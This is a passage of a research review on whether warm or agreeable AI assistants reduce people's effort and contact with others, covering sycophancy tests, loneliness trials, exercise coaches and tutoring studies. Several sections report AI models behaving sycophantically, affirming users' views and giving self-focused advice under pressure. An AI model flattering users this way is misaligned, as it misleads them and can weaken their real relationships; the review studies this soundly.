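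Tests of newer models also suggest that warmth and agreement do not always occur together. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. An AI played a user who kept pressing for a favourable answer over five messages. A second AI scored each conversation for sycophancy and, separately, for whether the model had properly acknowledged the user's feelings.

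With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. Conversations about family and friends had the most failures. Across all topics, 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a test that stops at one message would miss most of them.

Telling the models to put accuracy first cut sycophancy sharply, but it also made them colder. Gemini's sycophancy fell from 64% to 7%, while its failures to acknowledge feelings properly rose from 5.5% to 42%. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a third set of instructions on four models, telling them to be both firm and proportionately warm. This cut sycophancy by about half or more in all four without making them colder. In GPT-6-Astra, for example, sycophancy fell from 27% to 8%. The researchers had tuned these instructions to their own scoring rules,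 so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. But the result shows that a model can acknowledge someone's feelings without giving in to them.

None of these studies repeats the warmth training on a current leading model. Ibrahim and colleagues' five models all date from 2024, and Shi and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for larger systems. It is still unclear whether extra training for warmth would make GPT-6-Astra or Claude Fable more sycophantic.

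### Ratings, Reddit and real apologies

In Cheng and colleagues' two preprint experiments, participants rated statements about what they *should* do to make amends, but nobody had to apologise to anyone. Someone who has just decided that they were in the right will almost automatically disagree with "I should apologize for what happened", so the ratings are close to a second measure of whether participants thought they were right. In real life, people also apologise when they think they were right, because they miss the other person or want to keep the peace. Asking participants' friends and partners a week later whether the participants had been in touch would make for a stronger study.

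The live chats were about past conflicts, deliberately chosen to be minor. Some people may have settled theirs long ago and had little left to repair. The effect could be larger for a fresh argument, because people haven't yet made up their minds, or smaller, because the other person is still there to give their side.

Participants came from the online platform Prolific, and the survey's racial categories suggest that they were mostly or entirely American. About three-quarters were white. In places where people apologise to restore harmony regardless of who was at fault, an AI's verdict might matter less.

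The human answers in the comparison of 11 models were also an unusual baseline. They came mainly from popular Reddit comments, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge probably reflect American norms. Strangers on r/AmITheAsshole are there to pass judgement and lose nothing by being harsh. A best friend would probably be much more likely to take the student's side, so the comparison doesn't show that AI is more agreeable than the people users would otherwise have talked to. But the friend might also know the study partner, and could point out that the partner had only been trying to help.

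## Whether AI support reduces effort with other people

A friend who knows the study partner can correct the student's view only if the student talks to the friend. Support from an AI assistant could make that conversation less likely by making the friend seem like hard work. The assistant answers within seconds at any hour, and the student doesn't have to support it in return. The friend may not reply until the next day, may misunderstand the story, and may want to talk about their own bad week. Friends have always been like this, but it could feel more tiring to someone who has just been understood without trouble.

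Talking to an assistant could also make a conversation with a friend seem unnecessary, an effect called conversational sufficiency. People often call a friend because they need to tell somebody what happened. A student who has spent half an hour telling an assistant may no longer feel that need, even though the friend might have said something the assistant didn't.

Friendships are partly made of conversations about problems, and a friend who never hears about a failed test can't offer to revise together. Having fewer of these conversations isn't always a loss, though, since friends get tired of hearing the same story four times.

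### After a single conversation

Ibrahim and colleagues tested both possibilities in five preregistered studies of sycophantic AI and relationships, with 3,075 participants in total. They used GPT-4o to build a sycophantic assistant, which affirmed the user's views and reasoning, and a neutral one, which stayed impartial and offered several perspectives.

In Study 1, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on and rated how important different kinds of support would be from either someone close to them or an AI. In Study 2, 391 people discussed their situation with one of the two assistants and rated the support they had received.

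| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from AI (d) | Sycophantic AI rated above neutral AI (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

The sycophantic assistant was therefore better than the neutral one at giving people what they usually want from friends and family, but it did not inform them any better.

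In Study 3, 592 people each named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed their situation with one of the assistants, and then rated how they expected a talk with that person about the same situation to go. People who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). Both differences were small, though slightly larger when the person named was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

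The study didn't measure whether participants went on to have the conversation. Someone who expects a friend to need more explanation might avoid the friend or explain more carefully. Feeling that you have talked enough seems closer to deciding not to call, but it could also mean that the problem is solved. Both groups had talked to an AI, so the study can't show how far talking to an AI at all replaces talking to a friend.

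It's also uncertain how much of this is due to warmth. The researchers kept the instructions on tone constant, but the assistants may still have differed in slightly more than agreement. GPT-4o tends to validate people without being told to, so the researchers added a step that removed validating or affirming language from the neutral assistant's replies. That step could easily have deleted a sentence like "it makes sense that you feel like quitting", which accepts a feeling without endorsing a plan. The higher ratings for emotional support would fit this explanation, though people may also feel cared for simply because someone agrees with them. The results are therefore mainly about agreement, possibly with some effect of warmth. None of the studies included an assistant that was plainly warm but took no side.

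### Three weeks of agreement

In Study 4, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks, assigning each to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. People with an assistant had 12 conversations with it, each at least seven turns long, on topics they picked from a list of 16. The researchers wrote the topics around questionable choices, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement could do some harm in such cases. Everyday questions would probably produce smaller effects.

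People with the sycophantic assistant ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70). But they didn't report spending less time with others (d = −0.03). Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people's perceptions changed but their behaviour did not.

That is the most natural reading, though the study can't rule out a small change in behaviour. With roughly 340 people in each group, the true difference in time could be a fall of almost 0.2 standard deviations, about as large as the effect on satisfaction. Measuring time also misses changes in how people use it. The student could spend the same three evenings a week with friends and never mention the failed test.

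Satisfaction seems to have fallen because participants compared other people with the AI. Those with the neutral assistant felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, while the gap was only 0.13 points with the sycophantic assistant. How understood participants felt by other people did not differ reliably between the groups (d = −0.08), so the gap narrowed mostly because the AI scored higher. In a statistical model, the narrower gap accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. The model relies on correlations between self-reports, but it fits the idea that friends can seem worse by comparison without having changed.

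Another explanation is that the sycophantic assistant turned people against those they were complaining about. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 1,099 more people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. Three weeks of conversations might still have that effect.

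People with the sycophantic assistant also came closer to treating it as a confidant. Participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one (d = 0.19).

People with the sycophantic assistant reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people with either of the others, which doesn't fit the idea that agreement simply makes people passive. Following through would take some effort, but the researchers' analysis found that the sycophantic assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others. For example, someone who followed a suggestion to stop making time for a demanding friend would put less effort into that friendship.

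This matters more if people would choose a sycophantic assistant for themselves. In Study 5, 500 people had short conversations with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants without knowing which was which, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chosen assistant understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so this preference was based on first impressions, and some people might have tired of constant agreement after a month.

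### Whom people say they would rather talk to

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) argues that people often start getting emotional support from AI by accident. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who will receive it, and gets a sympathetic reply. The experience is better than they expected, so they become more likely to confide in the AI next time and less likely to confide in a person. The researchers call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices influence later ones.

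Their paper argues from existing evidence, most directly a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o) for five minutes a day. The researchers assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. They also varied whether people typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to a more engaging one. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather confide in another person or an AI about personal matters.

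| Assigned topic | Change in preference for humans | Change in preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Negligible | Negligible |

ChatGPT was apparently supportive enough to shift people's preferences without being told to act as an emotional supporter. But the trial does not fit the argument about accidents very well, because the researchers told the personal group to have personal conversations. The non-personal group most resembles people who use AI for work, and its preferences hardly changed. The open-ended group is better evidence because its members could drift between kinds of topics, although some may have wanted to talk about their feelings from the first day.

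The trial also measured loneliness and how much people socialised with others, and neither differed significantly between the assigned groups. A month of personal conversations changed what people said they would prefer but had no detectable effect on how much they socialised. The engaging voice, the closest the trial came to adding warmth, made no reliable difference to either outcome. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show what would have happened without one.

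Reports of the trial often emphasise a different result. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and socialise less. But the researchers did not assign how much people used it, so those with nobody to see may have used it more because they had more time.

In August, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) published two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would like to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other, whatever their preference, for a five-minute text conversation. They instructed both kinds of listener to be supportive and empathetic. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in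 the other.

People rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had asked for the AI. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, even if they had asked for a human. This is better evidence for path dependence than the month-long trial, because participants were assigned to the AI at random. But the human listeners were strangers typing in an online study, so the experiments don't show that people would prefer an AI to a friend or relative. They also didn't follow people to see whom they confided in next.

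### Loneliness and actual contact

Trials of companion chatbots often measure loneliness, which is how people feel about their relationships. Loneliness can fall even while someone sees fewer people, so a study that measures only loneliness can't show whether people are making less effort with other people.

The University of British Columbia trial is mainly of this kind. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they had never met, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. 404 Media reports that loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted a person and by around 2% in each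 of the other two groups.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. But their loneliness fell no more than the journal writers' did. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they support someone else, and a chatbot doesn't need support. Students did reciprocate more often when talking to a person.

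If loneliness makes people look for company, a chatbot that improves their mood but leaves them as lonely as before should not reduce that motivation much. The trial did not test this, because the researchers did not report how much the students saw of their other friends. The only evidence about contact is that students paired with a person were the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended. With about 100 students in each group, the trial could also have missed a small change in loneliness from talking to Sam.

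A much larger French experiment did measure contact. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. A Fortune article, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), puts the number of participants at 12,365. The people assigned to talk to an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the others. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

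*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers' plan for the experiment, set out two opposite predictions. AI could make people more sociable by helping them cope with their feelings (the "complement" mechanism), or it could be a convenient alternative that crowds out efforts to see people (the "substitution" mechanism). The result favours substitution and is the most direct evidence here that personal conversations with AI can reduce contact with other people.

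The size of any effect matters because an experiment this large can detect very small effects. About 8,000 people were expected to finish, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. If the number of dinners people eat alone each week has a standard deviation of two or three, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations would be one extra dinner alone every six or seven weeks. Few users would notice that, though it could still add up across millions of them.

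The experiment also can't show why the conversations reduced contact. The control group had no daily task, so the difference could come from the AI's replies, the time the conversations took, or thinking about personal problems every day for a month. Fréget told Fortune that the AI might sometimes reinforce people's grievances or prolong their brooding, leaving them slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. If so, comfort isn't the cause, and a cold assistant that kept people brooding could have the same effect. A comparison group that wrote about their problems in a diary each day would have helped separate these explanations.

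### Losing contact without any comfort

AI can also reduce contact with people just by being useful, even when its tone is cold. A student stuck on a regression question in the evening used to have to message someone, and the conversation might have led to weekend plans. If an AI assistant can explain regression, the student no longer has that reason to message anyone.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty of these assistants. Participants mostly used AI for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

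People who went two weeks without AI had more in-person interactions than the one-day group (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt slightly less lonely (by 0.10). Their daily reports showed the gap in interactions widening over the two weeks. They also spent more time socialising by the end, although the average increase over the whole period was not statistically significant. They didn't work any less. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% said they had turned to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. Another explanation people gave was that they spent less time on their devices.

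These people knew they had given up AI, and some may have reported being more sociable because they expected to be. The researchers included the one-day group partly to reduce this problem, since everyone then gave up AI for at least a day. Participants also had to be willing to abstain for $40 a week, which would have excluded anyone who depended heavily on AI for their job or for company.

The result calls for caution in interpreting the French experiment, which compared people who use AI with people who don't. If practical help alone can reduce contact, that comparison will overstate the effect of the AI's sympathy. Ibrahim and colleagues gave both groups in their study an assistant and found no difference between them in time spent with others. That would make sense if using AI itself reduces contact and the style of its replies makes little difference.

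### Twelve months of surveys

Experiments lasting a few weeks could miss changes that build up slowly. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people increased their use of social chatbots, they tended to report more emotional isolation later, and those who became more isolated tended to use chatbots more later.

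The survey measured feelings about relationships and not how often people saw each other. Isolation came from a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict becoming less connected. That pattern fits lonely people turning to chatbots at least as well as chatbots making people lonely. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that the effects were small in both directions. He was reluctant to call them a spiral, because something else in a person's life, such as a divorce, could cause both. (The divorce is an illustration and not Folk's example.)

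*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, at two points in time. Sustained companionship with the characters predicted lower well-being, and less interaction with other people statistically explained part of the link. The app may have displaced contact with other people, but the same pattern would appear if people stopped going out during a bad few months and talked to the app instead.

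### People with nobody to call

AI support can't replace human contact that a person doesn't have. Someone who already eats every dinner alone, for example, may be talking to an AI instead of watching television. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, found that people often turned to AI when they were isolated or when the support they had felt insufficient. Many of them still thought human relationships were important.

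Warmth seems to help such people in the moment. In experiments described by Knowledge at Wharton, a University of Pennsylvania business school publication, people talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot that was useless, helpful, or both helpful and empathetic, friendly and upbeat. The useless chatbot didn't reduce their loneliness, the helpful one reduced it a little, and the friendly one reduced it most, about as much as talking with another person. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* likewise found that the benefit depended especially on whether the chatbot made people feel heard, and that people underestimated how much it would help.

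The comparison between the helpful chatbot and the friendly one is useful because it varied warmth, which almost none of the longer studies did. But it measured loneliness right after a conversation and did not measure contact with other people. An hour of relief could still reduce contact if it comes when someone would otherwise have phoned a friend. It could equally encourage a nervous person to call.

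There are some signs of benefits over longer periods. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, describes a study that gave Amazon Echo voice assistants to 34 people over 50 who lived alone. Their loneliness fell slightly over three months, and it fell more among those whose device had a screen for video calls. One participant used his to call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time. The device helped him reach another person by placing a call, and any sympathy it offered may have had nothing to do with it.

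Other evidence suggests that isolated people are most at risk. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Among people with small offline social networks, heavy use was associated with lower well-being, and the link was strongest for those who came mainly for companionship. As with the other surveys, unhappiness could have led to heavy use. But in their three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign on their main measures that people with weaker social networks reacted more strongly to the sycophantic assistant.

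The strongest argument that AI support leads people towards others may be that it lets them rehearse. In the August experiments, people expected a human listener to be more supportive than an AI (d = 0.43) but also considerably more judgemental (d = 0.71). Someone afraid of being judged might find it easier to practise with an AI first. An article in the newspaper To Vima notes that companion apps can play the user's partner so that the user can prepare for a difficult conversation. The diary participant Fighting used an AI's suggested method in a real conversation with a partner and thought it had helped.

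Rehearsal could also produce conversational sufficiency. A student who practises the whole apology with an assistant that plays the study partner and accepts it graciously may feel that the matter is settled. Practising with an assistant that plays the partner as still hurt would be less pleasant, but the student would finish knowing that the real conversation hadn't happened yet. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) notes that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to whether repeated AI support strengthens, redirects or displaces people's existing relationships. A researcher studying rehearsal could learn a good deal by asking the study partner a week later whether the student had apologized.

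## Trials of coaches and tutors that differ in warmth

Most of the experiments so far measured what people thought or intended after a kind or agreeable reply. A more direct test gives people a goal, such as walking more or finishing their homework, and varies how kindly an AI helps them pursue it. If warmth displaces effort, people with the kinder helper should walk or study less than people with an equally useful but colder one.

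Several trials come close to this, but most are small and short. The warmer helper usually differed in some other way too, such as repeating its instructions or leaving people freer to ignore its advice.

### Three exercise coaches on WhatsApp

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of a coach that used WhatsApp to help inactive young adults become more active. All three ran on GPT-4o. After a first conversation about what was holding the person back, the coach checked in every two days with the same questions: how the person had been, whether they had done the planned exercise, and how they had felt while doing it. The versions differed as follows:

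- The non-empathetic coach had instructions not to express empathy.
- The standard coach had instructions to be empathetic, and GPT-4o decided how.
- The empathetic coach had the same instructions plus a component that looked for remarks such as "I could have done better". It then picked the kinds of response that health professionals tend to give to such remarks.

Participants used each of the three versions for a week, then used all three again, for a total of six weeks. The order varied between people. Of the 33 who started, 16 quit before trying every version and the researchers excluded four more for incomplete surveys or a faulty setup, which left 13.

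| Average | Non-empathetic | Standard | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily steps, self-reported | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Change in steps over a week | −96 | +82 | +99 |
| Intention to follow the advice (1–5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Confidence in being able to follow it (1–5) | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the abstract reports that the more empathetic versions were associated with "a larger overall average increase in step counts". This refers to the second row, where the coaches differ by less than 200 steps and the margins of error range from about 800 to 1,350. Li and colleagues cite a review of 19 trials in which older exercise chatbots added about 735 steps a day. Changing a coach's tone probably has a smaller effect than having a coach at all, and 13 people are far too few to detect it.

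According to the abstract, people's intention to follow the advice also improved faster with the empathetic coach. Both intention and confidence rose by 0.011 points per day more than with the non-empathetic coach, or almost half a point over six weeks. But average scores on both measures were lowest with the empathetic coach, so much of this rise was catching up from a lower start. The two results were only just significant (p = .031 and .047), and probably would not be after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

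The dropout figures are only weak evidence that warmth keeps people from quitting. Of the 18 people who quit, nine had last used the non-empathetic coach, six the standard one and three the empathetic one. If people were equally likely to quit each version, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. Many also left early, when the version they were using depended mostly on which one they had started with.

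Participants had trouble telling the coaches apart. On average, they rated the coaches' empathy 4.6, 4.8 and 5.0, in the order of the table. One person said in an exit interview that they "did not really care about it being empathetic". But the coaches' wording did differ. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 237 of the conversations and rated the non-empathetic coach clearly lower on all three aspects of empathy. Its scores for the other two coaches did not reliably differ, so the trial is closer to comparing one cold coach with two warm ones.

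The step counts don't show an effect of empathy, so they don't support the abstract's favourable reading. Li and colleagues suggest that empathy influenced people without their noticing it, which can happen, but the step counts give no evidence that it did here. The trial also gives no sign that empathy made people walk less, though it was too small to rule that out.

The clearest change was that reported steps rose by about 69 for each day in the study, whichever coach people had. Participants often credited accountability, and one felt "pressured to do something" because the coach would ask again. The study had no group without a coach, so some of the rise may have happened anyway. But if people walk more because they are asked, a warm coach that asks every two days may do as well as a cold one that asks just as often.

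### Older coaches and tutors

In 2005, Bickmore and Picard's *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* reported a controlled experiment with 101 users of an animated exercise coach called Laura, comparing a version that tried to build a relationship with the user to one that did not. After four weeks, people with the relationship-building version liked Laura more and were more eager to keep working with her. 70% of them said a sentimental goodbye, compared with 32% of the others.

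These results show that people bonded with Laura, the coach, but that bond doesn't necessarily mean they exercised more. A similar agent later got older adults to walk more, but the comparison group received ordinary care without an agent, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of warmth.

AutoTutor is a tutoring program that teaches subjects such as physics and computer literacy through conversation. *A Motivationally Supportive Affect-Sensitive AutoTutor* describes a version that checks the student's answers, posture and face for signs of boredom, confusion and frustration, and then offers encouragement. D'Mello, Lehman, Sullins and colleagues compared it with a version that did not respond to emotion. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the supportive tutor, particularly at deeper levels of understanding.

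According to The Hechinger Report, AutoTutor might tell a bored student that the material can be dull and "I'm gonna try and help you get through it", which is close to solidarity language. It might tell a confused student "Just keep going and I am sure you will get it". This is closer to the encouragement that raises expectations than to sympathy alone, because it tells the student to persist and says that they can succeed. The supportive tutor also timed its messages for when a student seemed stuck.

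The experiment measured learning, not effort. But students who had greatly reduced their effort would be unlikely to learn more, so the result is indirect evidence against displacement among beginners.

In *Tough Love*, students read about computers while an animated character reacted with either positive or negative emotion. The study also found that the character's emotion influenced only students who knew little about the topic. Beginners may rely more on a tutor's reaction because they have less evidence of their own about how they are doing. Similarly, the warm chatbot in Oleksa's thesis seemed to sway people more when they were unsure of their first answer. If this is right, a trial that averages over all students could miss an effect on those who are struggling.

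### Encouragement during homework

The study most like our statistics student's situation used a small humanoid robot. *Motivating Students' Self-study with Goal Reminder and Emotional Support* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2025) had students at Purdue University bring their own work and study for two hours with the robot beside them. The robot first helped them set a specific goal, such as solving three programming problems. It then mimicked reading a book on a tablet, occasionally turning the page.

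For one group, the robot did nothing more until the end. For the other two, it spoke four to six times, when the student seemed distracted or after half an hour without a remark. It either reminded students of their goal ("Remember, your goal is to…") or encouraged them ("You're making great progress on your reading!"). A researcher controlled the robot from another location. The analysis covered 74 students.

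| | Silent robot | Goal reminders | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell short of the goal | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Met the goal exactly | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Did more than the goal | 9 | 9 | 13 |

Encouraged students exceeded their goals slightly more often, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = .88). The robot's encouraging remarks and goal reminders also seemed about equally good at getting distracted students back to work. Students resumed work within half a minute after 31 of 37 encouraging remarks and 30 of 40 goal reminders. Some would have refocused anyway, but the researchers didn't record how often students did so with the silent robot.

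One student recalled the encouraging robot saying "we got this", solidarity language that might have invited outsourcing. "You're making great progress" is about progress rather than commitment, and Fishbach and Dhar's distinction suggests that this could lead people to ease off. Neither phrase seems to have done much harm. But the robot plainly couldn't do anyone's homework, and with about 25 students per group, the study could reliably detect only large effects.

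Students described the robot as "a study buddy" when it encouraged them. When it gave goal reminders, one student felt that it was "staring and judging me" and finished the work for that reason. Company and accountability may both keep people working, in which case an assistant could offer either.

Cho and colleagues also found that students who treated the robot as a social being, for example by thanking it, were more likely to reach their goals. They see this as a reason to build a good relationship between student and robot. However, they counted this behaviour partly at the end of the session, when students who had just finished early were probably in a better mood to thank a robot. The comparison with the silent robot is less reliable than the one between encouragement and goal reminders, because the researchers recruited in two phases and paid the silent-robot group half as much.

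### Friendly help with a short task

In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) measured how much people did and how well they did it. Participants imagined arriving in a foreign capital without their phone or documents, and had eight minutes to find their embassy on a map. A chatbot called NAVI gave directions one step at a time. It was friendly and encouraging for 155 people, and brief and task-focused for 157.

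With the friendly version, 76% of participants found the embassy, compared with 62% with the direct one (roughly d = 0.35). Those who used the friendly version were also more satisfied with the conversation (d = 0.36), but their effort did not visibly differ. Women sent about half a message more to the friendly version and men sent practically the same number to both, though neither difference was reliable. Messages were also about the same length.

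The better result may not be due to tone, because the friendly NAVI also repeated its instructions when someone seemed confused and sometimes commented on nearby landmarks. Repeating a direction is informational support and an obvious way to help someone who has lost their place on a map. A fairer test would have let the direct version repeat its instructions too, while keeping its curt tone.

Another 158 people clicked through written directions without a chatbot, and they found the embassy more often than either of the other groups. Derner and colleagues suggest that asking questions and reading replies took time and attention that this simple task didn't require. People who often used chatbots were more satisfied with NAVI but less likely to find the embassy, so satisfaction didn't reliably show whether the help had worked.

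*The Impact of Empathy in Conversational AI* (Brunswicker, Rashidian and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial most relevant to solidarity language. In it, 277 people in Chicago were given a scenario in which a tenant was trying to get a deposit back from a landlord. Some used a chatbot with impersonal wording, such as "This problem can be solved". Others used one that followed the same legal reasoning but said "We can solve this together" and "Let us think this through", and added statements of care. A third group read a page of frequently asked questions.

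Afterwards, participants rated how much thinking and mental effort the task had taken. Getting answers from a chatbot made the work feel easier. Average scores ranged from 7.4 to 8.2 in the four chatbot groups, compared with around 11 among people who read the page. Whether the chatbot said "we" made no reliable difference to the ratings.

Brunswicker and colleagues treat lower effort as a benefit, which is reasonable for someone who just wants their deposit back but would be less welcome to someone who needed to understand the law for the next dispute. People's ratings of lower effort could also mean either that the task had become easier or that they had thought about it less carefully. The circuit-board students showed how unreliable such reports can be.

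Half of the participants read a version of the story meant to make them angry. People who weren't angry found the empathetic chatbot more trustworthy than the impersonal one, but angry people did not. This trust result is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about which groups read the angry story and which used the empathetic chatbot. The inconsistency matters less for the effort result, because the averages of the four chatbot groups are so close that swapping their labels would hardly change it.

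### Kindness that leaves people free to refuse

A coach sometimes has to tell people that their plan is bad. In *Polite But Boring*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested how a chatbot should do this. They asked 158 people to imagine being about to do something unwise or wasteful, such as ordering fast food despite high blood pressure, and the chatbot then corrected them. A direct correction was "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese", and a polite one began "I respect your choice, but have you considered…". In a third style, the chatbot hesitated and let its disapproval slip out as if by accident.

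Participants wrote down how the reply had affected their intention, and a researcher who didn't know which style they had seen sorted the answers.

| Effect on the original plan | Direct | Polite | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would change it | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| No effect | 52% | 27% | 40% |

The remaining answers came from people who had reconsidered but not changed their minds. People also rated the polite correction as much more persuasive than the direct one (d = 0.81). Many responded to the direct chatbot with reactance, an urge to resist someone who seems to be limiting one's freedom. One wrote that it "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm".

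This is a large difference, but it reflects bossiness more than warmth. The polite replies mostly offered a choice where the direct ones gave an order, and few people would write an assistant that opens with "You should not". Participants also often found the polite replies bland, and one said of the reply, "I would probably just forget about it." They answered immediately and about an imagined dinner, so the study couldn't show whether they would have forgotten it.

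People can also work harder with a less warm coach. Cox and colleagues describe a study by Rea and colleagues in which a robot encouraged people to exercise. People saw the polite robot as friendly but sometimes disingenuous, while the impolite one made them feel more competitive and exercise harder. Similarly, in Irwin and colleagues' plank experiment, people held the position longer with a silent partner than with an encouraging one. Exercise may be a special case, since rivalry can push someone through a few more minutes of discomfort but is unlikely to help them understand conditional probability.

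A trial by Chauvin and colleagues, which Li and colleagues summarise, also involved freedom to choose. Older French adults had one session with a virtual exercise coach. The less directive versions seemed more empathetic, and they raised people's motivation and their confidence in overcoming obstacles to exercise. All the coaches used a broadly empathetic counselling style, so the difference may again have come from how much they steered people.

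A Belgian experiment during the pandemic tested a chatbot that expressed both empathy and respect for choice, and found no overall benefit. In *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot*, Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues (2023) had 196 unvaccinated adults ask a chatbot about the vaccines. With half of them, the chatbot also used phrases such as "I understand your concern" and said that the decision was theirs. That half felt no freer to choose than the others and asked about as many questions (8.2 versus 8.8). They were slightly less willing to use the chatbot again, but the difference was not statistically significant.

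The kind phrases did seem to lower people's sense of autonomy when the chatbot kept replying that it didn't understand. When it gave this reply in about 13% of its answers, people with the empathetic version felt less autonomy than people with the plain one, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Perhaps people were irritated to read "I understand your concern" from a program that had just failed to understand their question. But only 44 people ever got such a reply, so the finding rests on few conversations. Wrong answers were about three times as common and had no such effect. Current assistants rarely reply that they don't understand, so this problem may be disappearing.

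*New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey and colleagues, 2025) reviews AI systems that use motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons to change. It includes three randomised trials, with 172, 287 and 233 smokers, that compared such a chatbot with a neutral or confrontational one. Their main outcomes were measures such as intention to quit and how well people got on with the chatbot, not whether anyone stopped smoking. Only three of the review's 15 studies reported substantial changes in behaviour.

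### The trials side by side

The table covers the trials since 2023 that measured effort or something close to it. "No clear difference" means the result was not statistically significant.

| Trial | What differed | Effort measured | Result for the warmer version | Size | People compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Empathy of an exercise coach | Self-reported steps | No clear difference | 4,885 against 4,741 a day | 13 |
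| Cho and colleagues | Encouragement or goal reminders from a robot | Reaching a study goal | No clear difference | 74% against 69% | 53 |
| Derner and colleagues | Friendly or direct directions | Messages sent | No clear difference | Half a message more at most | 312 |
| Brunswicker and colleagues | "We" and caring phrases, or impersonal wording | Self-rated mental effort | No clear difference | Under one point either way | 186 |
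| Trzebiński and colleagues | Empathy and respect for choice, or neither | Questions asked | No clear difference | 8.2 against 8.8 | 196 |
| Cox and colleagues | Polite or direct correction | Stated intention to change | Higher | 33% against 11% | 106 |

None of these measures fell significantly with the warmer version. The only one that rose was an intention, and the colder version in that trial gave orders. People also did better at finding the embassy with the friendlier version, and beginners learned more from the friendlier AutoTutor. Both friendlier versions gave people something besides kindness, such as a repeated direction or a well-timed prompt. Harm from warmth appeared when the Belgian chatbot kept failing to understand people, and among exercisers who worked harder for a rude robot.

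The lack of clear differences is only weak evidence that warmth is harmless. Even the largest comparison, with about 155 people per version, had fewer than half the participants needed to reliably detect an effect of d = 0.2. An effect that small could add up over a year of revision, even though it would hardly matter in a one-off task like finding an embassy.

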